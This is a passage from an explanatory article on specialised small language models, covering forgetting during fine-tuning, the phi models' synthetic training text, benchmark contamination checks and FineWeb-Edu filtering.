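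Fu and colleagues also compare their specialised 11-billion-parameter model with LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model that averages 35.9% on the same arithmetic tests. This comparison is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks, because Flan-T5 already averaged 36.0% before the extra training. PaLM, another Google model, which they list at 60 billion parameters, averages 53.4%.

### What a model loses when it forgets

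Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters to make the new text more probable. Other tasks depend on the same parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise changes that harm those tasks. A lower score on a general benchmark can mean that the model has lost the knowledge being tested, or only that it no longer uses that knowledge when asked.

The zeros on BIG-Bench Hard look like the latter. Many of its tasks have only a few answer options, so a model that had only lost its ability to reason should still guess some answers correctly. The step-by-step score also collapsed within the first 10,000 or so training examples, before most of the gain in arithmetic came.

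*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of loss. The researchers trained models on sequences from an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used those rules, but they could still interpret such sequences and use them for prediction. That ability decayed only after much longer fine-tuning.

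*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from. Some models specialised in code put their answers inside Python programs, or replied with a number when the question required a letter. A test that scores the written reply may mark such answers wrong even when the model has learned the fact. Biderman and colleagues' general tests use only the probabilities of the given options, so badly formatted replies can't explain the losses there. But a model trained heavily on code may also have become worse at estimating which ordinary sentence is more probable.

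Harmon and colleagues count forgetting question by question, because an average score can hide it. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), for example, fine-tuning on generated problems lowered Qwen-2-7B's score on the MATH competition problems from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the questions, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%. Fine-tuning can evidently cause forgetting even within the subject it is meant to teach.

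On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. If a model scores *a* before training and *b* afterwards on questions with *k* options, the share expected to go from right to wrong through guessing alone is

(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

The first factor estimates how many answers were lucky guesses, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. With four options and a score of 60% before and after, luck accounts for 5.3% of the questions. Harmon and colleagues subtract this amount from the forgetting they observe.

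After the correction, they found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, much less than earlier research had suggested. Models trained on LIMO's and s1's small sets of worked solutions barely changed. Narrow training on large amounts of code reasoning caused consistently high forgetting, while a broader mixture caused less. But the subject alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets, because among models that Alibaba had specialised by continued pre-training, the mathematical ones forgot more than the programming ones, whereas Biderman and colleagues found the reverse.

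Specialisation can also leave general scores intact. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested models adapted to German clinical text on German versions of HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. It found no catastrophic forgetting and, in several cases, a small improvement. The extra training in German may have offset some losses, so the result might not hold for an English model tested in English.

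### Mixing in general data

A common way to reduce forgetting is to keep some general text in the fine-tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that making general text 1% of the data prevented most forgetting, with little effect on learning the new subject. They pre-trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens.

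They measured forgetting by the model's loss on general web text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting it. This equation fits the results closely:

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* · *D*^*β* / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^*α* + *E*

*L*₀ and *L* are the losses before and after fine-tuning, *D* is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, *N* is the number of parameters and *p* is the share of general text mixed in. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks with model size. Mixing in general text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + *Bp* times larger.

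For code from GitHub, *α* is 0.61 and *B* is 1,512. With 1% general text, 1 + *Bp* is about 16, so the middle term falls to 16^(−0.61), or 18%, of its size without general text. The same equation implies that, without general text, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest model as for the largest.

A model's MMLU score may change even if its loss on web text rises only slightly, because predicting text and answering benchmark questions are different tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) confirms that mixing in pre-training text greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in instruction-tuned models. However, many developers publish a model's parameters without its pre-training text, so anyone fine-tuning such a model has to find a substitute.

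### Smaller updates and reinforcement learning

LoRA is one way to limit how far a model moves from its starting point. In Biderman and colleagues' code experiments, it worked better than weight decay and dropout, two standard methods for preventing overfitting. Biderman and colleagues recommend LoRA for instruction fine-tuning but not for continued pre-training, where models trained with it learned too little. Schulman (2025) reports in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in more situations than expected, so this shortfall may often be avoidable.

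Lower learning rates also reduce forgetting, according to *Forgetting in Language Models*, but they require many more training steps. Averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models takes less compute, but Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable. For two of the three models they tried, mixing in even a little of the original made the fine-tuned model worse.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers someone else has written, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more probable. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better than imitation when both reached similar performance on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern across several tasks and models.

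Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the model's answers move from those of the base model. They measure this with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) · ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a base model answers an arithmetic problem correctly in its own wording 50% of the time, correctly in a textbook's wording 1% of the time, and wrongly the other 49%. If it learns to imitate the textbook perfectly, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. If training rewards any correct answer, the model can drop only the wrong answers and keep the two correct wordings in their original proportions, for a divergence of ln(1/0.51), or 0.67. Both fine-tuned models always answer correctly, but the one that imitates the textbook has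 changed far more from the base model.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof for a very simple classifier. Imitation can disturb earlier predictions even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style. *Forgetting in Language Models* applies the same idea to general text mixed into the training data. Penalising the KL divergence on that text prevented forgetting better than training on it.

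Reinforcement learning isn't a complete solution. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting in published models trained with either method, and one of the worst cases, a Qwen math model, had been trained with reinforcement learning. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the method. Reinforcement learning also needs answers that can be checked and a model that sometimes gets them right, so it is poorly suited to teaching facts the model has never seen.

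### Whether small models forget more

The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Bethune and colleagues found a strong effect of size, but all their models were very small by current standards. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot much less than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Harmon and colleagues saw only a slight advantage for larger models after continued pre-training. *CapTrack* (2026), which tests a wide range of abilities, found no consistent relation with size, although small models lost more of their ability to handle citations.

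Some of the disagreement may come from whether forgetting is counted in points or as a share of the original score, since a weak model has fewer points to lose. On the direct version of BIG-Bench Hard, Fu and colleagues' 250-million-parameter model lost 21 points, or 87% of its score, while their 11-billion-parameter model lost 28 points, or 59%.

*Forgetting in Language Models* reports that larger models pre-trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. Developers of many recent small models do the opposite, pre-training them on trillions of tokens to make up for their size. This makes the models strong on general tests, but it may also make them harder to specialise without damaging their general performance.

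### What a specialist gains

A small model can beat much larger ones on the task it was trained for. Training on 6,000 trivia questions, for example, lifted a model trained to imitate ChatGPT above a larger untuned model on Natural Questions. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) lists several recent cases. LiteResearcher, with 4 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of searching for information, and another model of that size outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5 series in a few negotiations over matters such as salary.

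The article, republished by O'Reilly, also describes Rosenblat's own chess experiment. A 15-million-parameter model, trained on a Mac mini, correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The experiment shows how much of a narrow skill a tiny model can learn. But Rosenblat pre-trained the model from scratch and did not compare it with a larger one, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning works or that the model would beat a general one.

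Chess puzzles allow a rough comparison between specialised and general models. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on puzzles and then improved by reinforcement learning, found the right first move in 48.1% of cases. General models varied widely in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026). On puzzles about an undefended piece, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8% and GPT-5 scored 96%. Specialisation can thus put a small model ahead of some much larger ones, though the best general models of 2025 were still well ahead of C1-4B.

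HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU would show almost none of this gain, because they don't test chess. A model trained only on chess moves would have to guess on all three. Even a subject that MMLU does cover counts for little in the total score. If fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40% to 90% on a subject with 100 questions, the model would get 50 more of the 14,042 questions right, a gain of 0.4 points. That is smaller than the test's margin of error, and forgetting in other subjects could easily cancel it.

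Some narrow training improves other skills. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that its chess-trained model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Both involve careful reasoning over many steps, which chess may exercise, but not the broad factual knowledge that MMLU requires.

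## Models trained on synthetic textbooks: phi-1.5 and phi-4

Fine-tuning, whether on a thousand examples or a whole subject, leaves a model dependent on what it learned in pre-training. For its phi models, Microsoft changed the pre-training text itself, using a larger language model to write much of it in the style of a textbook. Phi-1.5, from September 2023, has 1.3 billion parameters and scored 44.4% on ARC-Challenge, one point above the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On HellaSwag and MMLU it was 8 to 10 points behind. Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and came within 2 points of a model five times its size on MMLU, but it answered hardly any of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions.

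### How the text is made

Li and colleagues chose their 20,000 topics from areas such as science, daily activities and people's understanding of what others think. They had an existing language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like passages on these topics, with samples of web text in the prompts to vary the passages. They added the 7 billion tokens they had used for phi-1, an earlier model that writes Python code. Of these, 6 billion were human-written code that had passed a quality filter. The ordinary prose was all synthetic, but the human-written code made up about a fifth of the whole collection, which Li and colleagues call almost exclusively synthetic.

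Phi-1.5 trained on 150 billion tokens in all, so it went over the new synthetic text about six times.

The process for phi-4 was much more elaborate. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset totalling about 400 billion tokens. The team started with "seeds", such as passages from web pages, books and code. For web and code seeds, they selected pages with educational potential, split them into passages and scored each passage for its facts and reasoning. A language model then turned the useful passages into exercises, discussions or structured reasoning tasks, and a model criticised and revised the drafts.

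Suppose a hiker complains on a forum that pasta took ages to cook in a mountain hut. The synthetic version might be an exercise on why pasta cooks slowly at high altitude, with the answer that air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and cooks food more slowly. The exercise would probably omit the hut's name because it is irrelevant to the question.

Abdin and colleagues also collected tens of millions of real problems from public websites and existing datasets. Many had no accurate solution, so the team had models answer them repeatedly and used the most common answer. When choosing seed questions, they dropped a question as too easy if all its answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if its answers were entirely inconsistent.

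Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, divided as follows:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, real and synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

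Phi-4's training data was carefully chosen, but with more than 3 trillion unique tokens, it is hardly narrow. Phi-1.5 is a much better test of whether a small amount of text can be enough.

### Why textbooks might teach more

Abdin and colleagues argue that ordinary text is often hard to learn from because people don't write in the order they think. A published solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, so a model trained to predict the next token has to predict the answer before any of the working appears, which is close to impossible. When a language model writes the solution, it generates each token from the ones before it, which makes the steps easier for another model to learn.

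The "Phi-4 Technical Report" also argues that if a fact appears only in forum posts, a model will learn that it belongs in forum posts and may not produce it in a conversation. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chatbot's answer makes it easier for the model to retrieve in conversation.

GPT-4o wrote some of phi-4's training text, and Abdin and colleagues call it phi-4's teacher. Yet phi-4 beats GPT-4o by 5.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 5.8 on the MATH competition problems. Copying GPT-4o alone wouldn't produce those leads, though filtering its answers by majority vote might. Much less of GPT-4o's knowledge of facts carried over. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4o scores 39.4% and phi-4 scores 3.0%.

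### Phi-1.5 against Llama-2-7B

To find out what the synthetic text contributed, Li and colleagues trained two more models with the same design. One, phi-1.5-web-only, used filtered web pages and code with no synthetic text. The other, phi-1.5-web, used a mixture. These are their scores in per cent, with three general models for comparison:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
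|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 44.4 | 47.6 | 37.6 |
| phi-1.5-web-only | 1.3 billion | 32.9 | 47.8 | 30.9 |
| phi-1.5-web | 1.3 billion | 44.9 | 48.4 | 37.9 |
| Falcon-RW-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 28.2 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 36.3 | 54.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 43.4 | 57.1 | 45.3 |

On ARC-Challenge, phi-1.5 scores one point higher than Llama-2-7B, a model five times its size. The margin of error for that difference is about 4 points if the models' errors are independent, so phi-1.5 effectively matches Llama-2-7B on this test. It clearly loses on the other two, trailing by 9.5 points on HellaSwag, where the margin of error is 1.4 points, and by 7.7 on MMLU, where it is 1.2.

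The scoring method probably favors phi-1.5 slightly. Li and colleagues used evaluation software that normally scores ARC by completion, which tends to shrink the differences between models. Llama-2-7B's HellaSwag score of 57.1% is low enough to suggest that they ranked endings by total log-probability, without correcting for length. Larger models usually gain more from that correction, so it would probably widen Llama's lead.

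The web-only model is close to a matched control. Compared with it, phi-1.5 scores 11.5 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 6.7 higher on MMLU, both far outside the margins, and about the same on HellaSwag (0.2 lower). Adding web text to the synthetic data changed each score by less than a point. The comparison is weaker because Li and colleagues list the number of training tokens for phi-1.5 and phi-1.5-web but not for the web-only model. They also trained each model only once, though chance is unlikely to explain an 11.5-point gap.

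The gain on MMLU is harder to interpret than the gain on ARC. MMLU normally requires models to answer with a letter, and phi-1.5's textbooks included exercises with answers, so the model may have had some practice at the format. Its training took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, older models began to score above chance on MMLU with less training than this if they had practised, and with more if they had not. Phi-1.5's above-chance score is therefore consistent with practice. But the web-only model also scored above chance without any synthetic exercises, so practice is unlikely to be the full explanation. Giving phi-1.5, its web-only control and Llama-2-7B the same practice questions would help to show how much practice contributed.

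If the evaluation used completion scoring, practice at choosing answer letters can't explain the ARC result, but the subject matter of the training data might. ARC consists of school science questions, and Li and colleagues had deliberately generated textbooks about science. That is a reasonable way to teach a model school science, but it makes ARC a favourable test for this data.

### Why HellaSwag did not move

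Li and colleagues' scores give some support to their suspicion that HellaSwag depends on memorised knowledge. All four models with 1.3 billion parameters in the table score between 46.6 and 48.4% on HellaSwag, although they trained on very different text. The two larger models score 54 and 57%, even though one of them, Falcon-7B, scores below phi-1.5 on both other tests. Filtering the web text also made little difference. The web-only model used about 15% of the web text that Falcon-RW-1.3B trained on and scored 1.2 points higher, within the margin of error. HellaSwag scores seem to have varied with the size of the model, or the total amount of text it processed in training, while ARC scores varied with the kind of text.

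One would expect this if the test draws on thousands of small facts about everyday tasks, such as how people wax skis or descale a kettle, because a clear explanation of evaporation wouldn't help much with those.

Another possible explanation is that much of a HellaSwag score reflects familiarity with how captions and how-to articles are worded, since Chizhov and colleagues found that models usually choose the same ending when the passage is removed. That should put a model trained only on textbooks at a disadvantage, but the web-only model was trained on a great deal of ordinary web prose and did no better. Better reasoning from the textbooks may have made up for less familiarity with web style. The model trained on both should then have gained from both, but its lead of 0.8 points over phi-1.5 is too small to show that it did.

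Even if Li and colleagues are right, this kind of knowledge differs from what TriviaQA tests. No HellaSwag question requires a model to produce a name or a date. They report no closed-book recall test, so evidence about factual knowledge has to come from phi-4.

### Phi-4 against a model five times its size

Abdin and colleagues compared phi-4 with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Both had been through instruction fine-tuning, so these scores, in per cent, reflect more than the pre-training text:

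| Test | phi-4 (14 billion) | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.4 | 64.4 |
| GPQA | 56.1 | 49.1 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 89.3 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 20.9 |

At scores this high, the margin of error for a difference between two MMLU scores is about 0.8 points, so Llama's 1.5-point lead is probably real, but small. Some of phi-4's 14-point lead on MATH comes from strict grading, because Llama models often failed to put their answers in the required format. Meta reports 77% for Llama on MATH. The comparison doesn't include HellaSwag.

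Fine-tuning also contributed a good deal to phi-4's results. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, phi-4 scored 82.8% on MMLU and 61.9% on MMLU-Pro, where it was still behind Llama. Abdin and colleagues then trained it on about 250,000 pairs of continuations, in which one continuation made a correct final answer more likely and the other made it less likely. More than half the pairs came from multiple-choice questions. This raised phi-4's scores to 84.8% on MMLU and 70.0% on MMLU-Pro. Its six-point lead over Llama on MMLU-Pro thus appeared only after training that closely resembled the test. The pairs may well have improved the model's reasoning too, but without the same training for Llama, the lead is weak evidence about the effect of synthetic pre-training text.

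On SimpleQA, Llama scores seven times as high as phi-4. The gap of 18 points on 4,326 questions is too large to be due to sampling error.

### Refusals and the SimpleQA score

Abdin and colleagues argue that the SimpleQA score misrepresents phi-4 because they trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer. Before that training, it almost never declined. When asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, for example, it would make up a plausible name.

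To change this, they took trivia questions, had phi-4 answer each one several times and estimated how often it was right. They fine-tuned it to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right and to decline those it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o write impossible questions, such as when a made-up person had crossed the Atlantic, and trained phi-4 to decline them.

The score they report is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share of all questions that a model gets right and *a* is the share it attempts, the formula simplifies to

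F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

A model that attempts every question and gets 6% right scores 6%. Abdin and colleagues imagine training it to get 3% right, get 3% wrong and decline the other 94%. Its score would drop to 5.7%, even though it would give 3 false answers per hundred questions instead of 94. Most users would prefer the retrained model, so the objection is fair.

Refusals explain only a small part of the 18-point gap, however, perhaps a few points. Abdin and colleagues estimate that small models such as phi-4 can answer 5 to 10% of SimpleQA's questions. Even if phi-4 guessed at every question and got 10% right, its score would be less than half of Llama's. Abdin and colleagues list false statements of fact among phi-4's weaknesses, including invented biographies of people with plausible names, and attribute them to the model's size.

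### What happens without ordinary web pages

Tests on base models avoid refusals, because base models haven't been trained to refuse. Abdin and colleagues trained two 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web pages, repeating each source more than 20 times. One model used only synthetic text, while the other used equal parts synthetic text and rewritten web pages. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below phi-3-medium, an earlier 14-billion-parameter model trained on both web and synthetic text.

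| Test | Synthetic text only | Synthetic text and rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

Training a model without web data can evidently lower its closed-book recall on TriviaQA by 15 points while its multiple-choice scores on MMLU and ARC stay level. Those two benchmarks alone therefore don't show whether a model can do without web data.

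The two 13-billion-parameter models are better matched with each other than with Phi-3-medium, which was slightly larger and used an older set of synthetic text. Of the two, the one trained with rewritten pages scored 7.1 points higher on TriviaQA. Rewriting a page keeps some of its facts, whereas an exercise inspired by the page may keep only the reasoning.

A further set of experiments comes closer to isolating the data. Abdin and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. A quarter of the text, made up of code, books and academic sources, was always the same, and they varied the other three-quarters. The figures are differences in points from the mixture they finally chose for phi-4:

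| What filled the other three-quarters | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | +3.3 | +1.9 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten pages | +0.6 | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| Synthetic text and ordinary web pages | −0.6 | +0.3 | +6.9 |
| All three in equal parts | −3.3 | +0.6 | +3.3 |

Replacing some of the synthetic text with ordinary web pages lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points and raised the TriviaQA score by 9.9. Model size and the amount of training were the same, so this is good evidence that the change in text caused both the loss and the gain. On ARC-Challenge, the mixtures differ by less than 2 points, which is too little to rank them.

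Rewritten pages didn't help with TriviaQA this time. The books and academic papers in the fixed quarter may already have supplied many of the facts the rewritten pages would have added. The models also trained for much less time, and rare facts may need more repetition.

To improve the model's knowledge, Abdin and colleagues chose a mixture with more web text than would have been best for MMLU. They were only partly successful. As a base model, phi-4 scored 3.0 points above phi-3-medium on MMLU and 1.1 above it on ARC-Challenge, but 0.7 below it on TriviaQA.

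Some of the loss of facts is intentional. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day as an example of information worth removing from a small model's training text, to leave more capacity for reasoning.

The filters may also have removed some facts unintentionally. Abdin and colleagues chose web pages with small classifiers trained on a language model's quality ratings, and found that the classifiers favoured science and technology. They built a separate process to recover good pages on arts, history, travel and entertainment, which are common trivia quiz subjects.

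### The charge of contamination

Many researchers suspected that the phi models' scores were inflated. Contamination is particularly hard to rule out with synthetic text, because the model that generates it was trained on much of the web, probably including copies of well-known benchmarks, and may reproduce their questions in other words. Phi-4's developers also collected exam-style problems from public websites, and they note that benchmarks such as MMLU were often compiled from questions on the web.

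Abdin and colleagues searched phi-4's training data for overlaps with 20 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and both ARC sets. They treated a document as contaminated if it shared with a test question either a run of 13 words that wasn't a common phrase or enough runs of 7 words. For example, they caught a training problem that gave the weight of a new rower and asked how many rowers were in the boat, while the test question gave the number of rowers and asked for the weight. The two problems shared most of a sentence, but the search would have missed the match if the training problem had been about cyclists in a van and the sentence had been reordered. Abdin and colleagues accept that their method can't catch rephrased questions.

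Writing new questions is a more convincing check. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. When other annotators were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set is, if anything, slightly easier.

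A model that has learned to solve this type of problem should do about equally well on both sets. These scores, in per cent, are from the revised version of the paper. The last column shows the drop when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt, using solved examples from outside GSM8K and a different answer phrase.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
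| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the phi family is systematically overfitted to GSM8K, meaning that its scores on that test overstate its ability. The evidence is good for phi-1.5. They describe their significance test as two-tailed, but the p-values they list are one-tailed. After doubling them to correct this, phi-1.5 is the only phi model with a significant drop under both prompts (*p* ≈ 0.005 each time). The phi-3 results change so much with the prompt that they're hard to interpret. We would expect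 a model that had memorised the test questions to do better on them with either prompt, but the 128k version of Phi-3-medium, which can take in more text at once than the 4k version, did not.

The drops are also small compared with the phi models' abilities. Phi-1.5 leads Llama-2-7B by 18 points on the old problems and still leads by 16 on new ones that it can't have seen. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, comes within 4 points of Llama-2-70B on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that an overfitted model can still reason, though less well than its benchmark score suggests.

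A drop also doesn't prove that test questions were in the training data. Across all the models, those that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on data very similar to the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either could easily happen with synthetic textbooks full of exercises, even if no test question was copied.

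GSM1k provides no direct evidence about ARC or MMLU. If phi-1.5's ARC-Challenge score were also inflated by 5 points, correcting it would turn the model's tie with Llama-2-7B into a 4-point deficit. Phi-1.5 already trails on HellaSwag and MMLU, and any inflation there would mean the true gap is larger.

For MMLU, the equivalent check is a version with newly collected or reworded questions, such as *MMLU-CF* (2024). Because the new questions may simply be harder, a lower score alone doesn't show contamination; phi-4's score would have to fall further than those of general models that had similar scores on the original. Such a test could show whether phi-4 really is within a couple of points of Llama-3.3-70B, but it couldn't separate knowledge from practice with the multiple-choice format, which helps on new questions too.

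### Phi-4 on a new mathematics competition

Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024, held after they had collected all the model's training data. The four tests contain 78 different questions. Each test has 25 multiple-choice questions with five options. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns none. Guessing on every question would score 30 out of 150 on average, and leaving every question blank would score 37.5.

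Phi-4 averaged more than 89, equivalent to about 15 right answers out of 25, and outscored some much larger models. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba with more than twice as many parameters, averaged 124.5 but generated four times as much text. Abdin and colleagues had three candidate versions of phi-4, which all scored above 89. They chose the final one before measuring its score, though they had seen the scores of the other two. That choice can't have mattered much, because all three scored so far above chance.

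The result makes it very unlikely that phi-4's score on MATH comes mainly from memorised answers. It doesn't rule out memorisation in earlier phi models, which had less thorough checks for contamination. The competition also doesn't test the factual knowledge needed for MMLU subjects such as law or history.

PhiBench, a private test that the phi-4 team wrote, covers a wider range of skills. Phi-4 scored 56.2% on it and Llama-3.3-70B scored 57.1%, which is consistent with the MMLU results. The questions were original, but the team used PhiBench to decide on phi-4's training data and settings, so it may favour their model.

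### The phi models since phi-4

Microsoft extended the Phi family with Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal in February 2025 (*Empowering innovation*, 2025) and three reasoning models that April (*One year of Phi*). A later model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, also handles images and was trained on about 200 billion tokens of text and images, according to VentureBeat.

In November 2026, Microsoft began replacing its phi models on personal computers with Aion Instruct, which has 2.3 billion parameters. Aion Instruct replaces Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). In Windows, it is due to replace the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi Silica, with general release planned for late January 2027 (Al-Joundi, 2026, *Microsoft Aion Instruct*).

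Aion's published scores look much like those of the phi models. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of Microsoft's documentation, reports that Microsoft measured 74.9% on GSM8K and 83.9% on IFEval, but 55.2% on MMLU and 28.2% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. According to the summary, Microsoft says it didn't train the model to excel at world knowledge. The listed benchmarks don't include TriviaQA or SimpleQA, so that statement isn't backed by a measurement of recall. Aion differs clearly from phi-4 on IFEval, where phi-4 scored only 63.0% with six times as many parameters.

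It isn't yet clear how far Aion follows the textbook recipe. Microsoft had not yet published the technical report when Al-Joundi announced the change in mid-November. Aion's MMLU score is unremarkable for its size. In Vollmer's tables, the general base models Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5-2B score 54.9% and 61.5%, although different prompts and scoring could account for a gap of a few points. In 2023, phi-1.5 beat Falcon-7B on MMLU by almost 11 points with less than a fifth of the parameters. Developers of general models have since become much more selective about their training text, which has probably removed much of that advantage.

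## Models trained on filtered web text: SmolLM2 and LittleLearner

Developers can also curate pre-training text by filtering it. They take pages that people wrote and discard those that a classifier rates as poor. The remaining pages keep their original names, dates and other details. Phi-1.5's web-only control, which was trained on filtered pages, scored well below phi-1.5 on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The company Hugging Face used newer filters to train SmolLM2 on trillions of tokens. LittleLearner, from research institutes in Tübingen and Zürich, is a much narrower experiment, with a filter that removes nearly everything American children learn after elementary school.

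### How FineWeb-Edu was made

FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, made it from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens that they had taken from a public web archive and cleaned with simple rules. One rule drops pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, as is typical of menus and keyword lists.

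They then had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large Meta model, grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under the prompt, a page earns points one at a time, the first for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for introducing ideas from the school curriculum coherently, and the fifth for being outstanding material for teaching children. An explanation of why leaves turn red might get a 4 and a hotel's booking page a 0. The prompt specifies primary and grade-school level because the model might otherwise have given high scores to highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

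A small classifier then graded the whole collection. An existing model turned each page into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned from 410,000 of the graded pages to predict the grade from a weighted sum of those numbers. On the other 50,000, its predictions of which pages had a grade of at least 3 matched Llama's grades fairly well (an F1 score of 82%). Penedo and colleagues kept every page with a predicted grade of 3 or more, which left less than a tenth of the tokens.

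The test of the FineWeb-Edu filter used identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for the FineWeb model. Only the training text differed, so the FineWeb model is a matched control.

The filter also changed which subjects the models did well on. Penedo and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

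| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia, biology | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia, sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia, the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

Wikipedia articles are written in much the same style across subjects, so the differences between the Wikipedia rows probably come from what the filter removed. Sport and entertainment are common quiz subjects, so a model trained on FineWeb-Edu could gain on MMLU and lose on TriviaQA, although perplexity is only indirect evidence of recall.

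### FineWeb-Edu against DCLM

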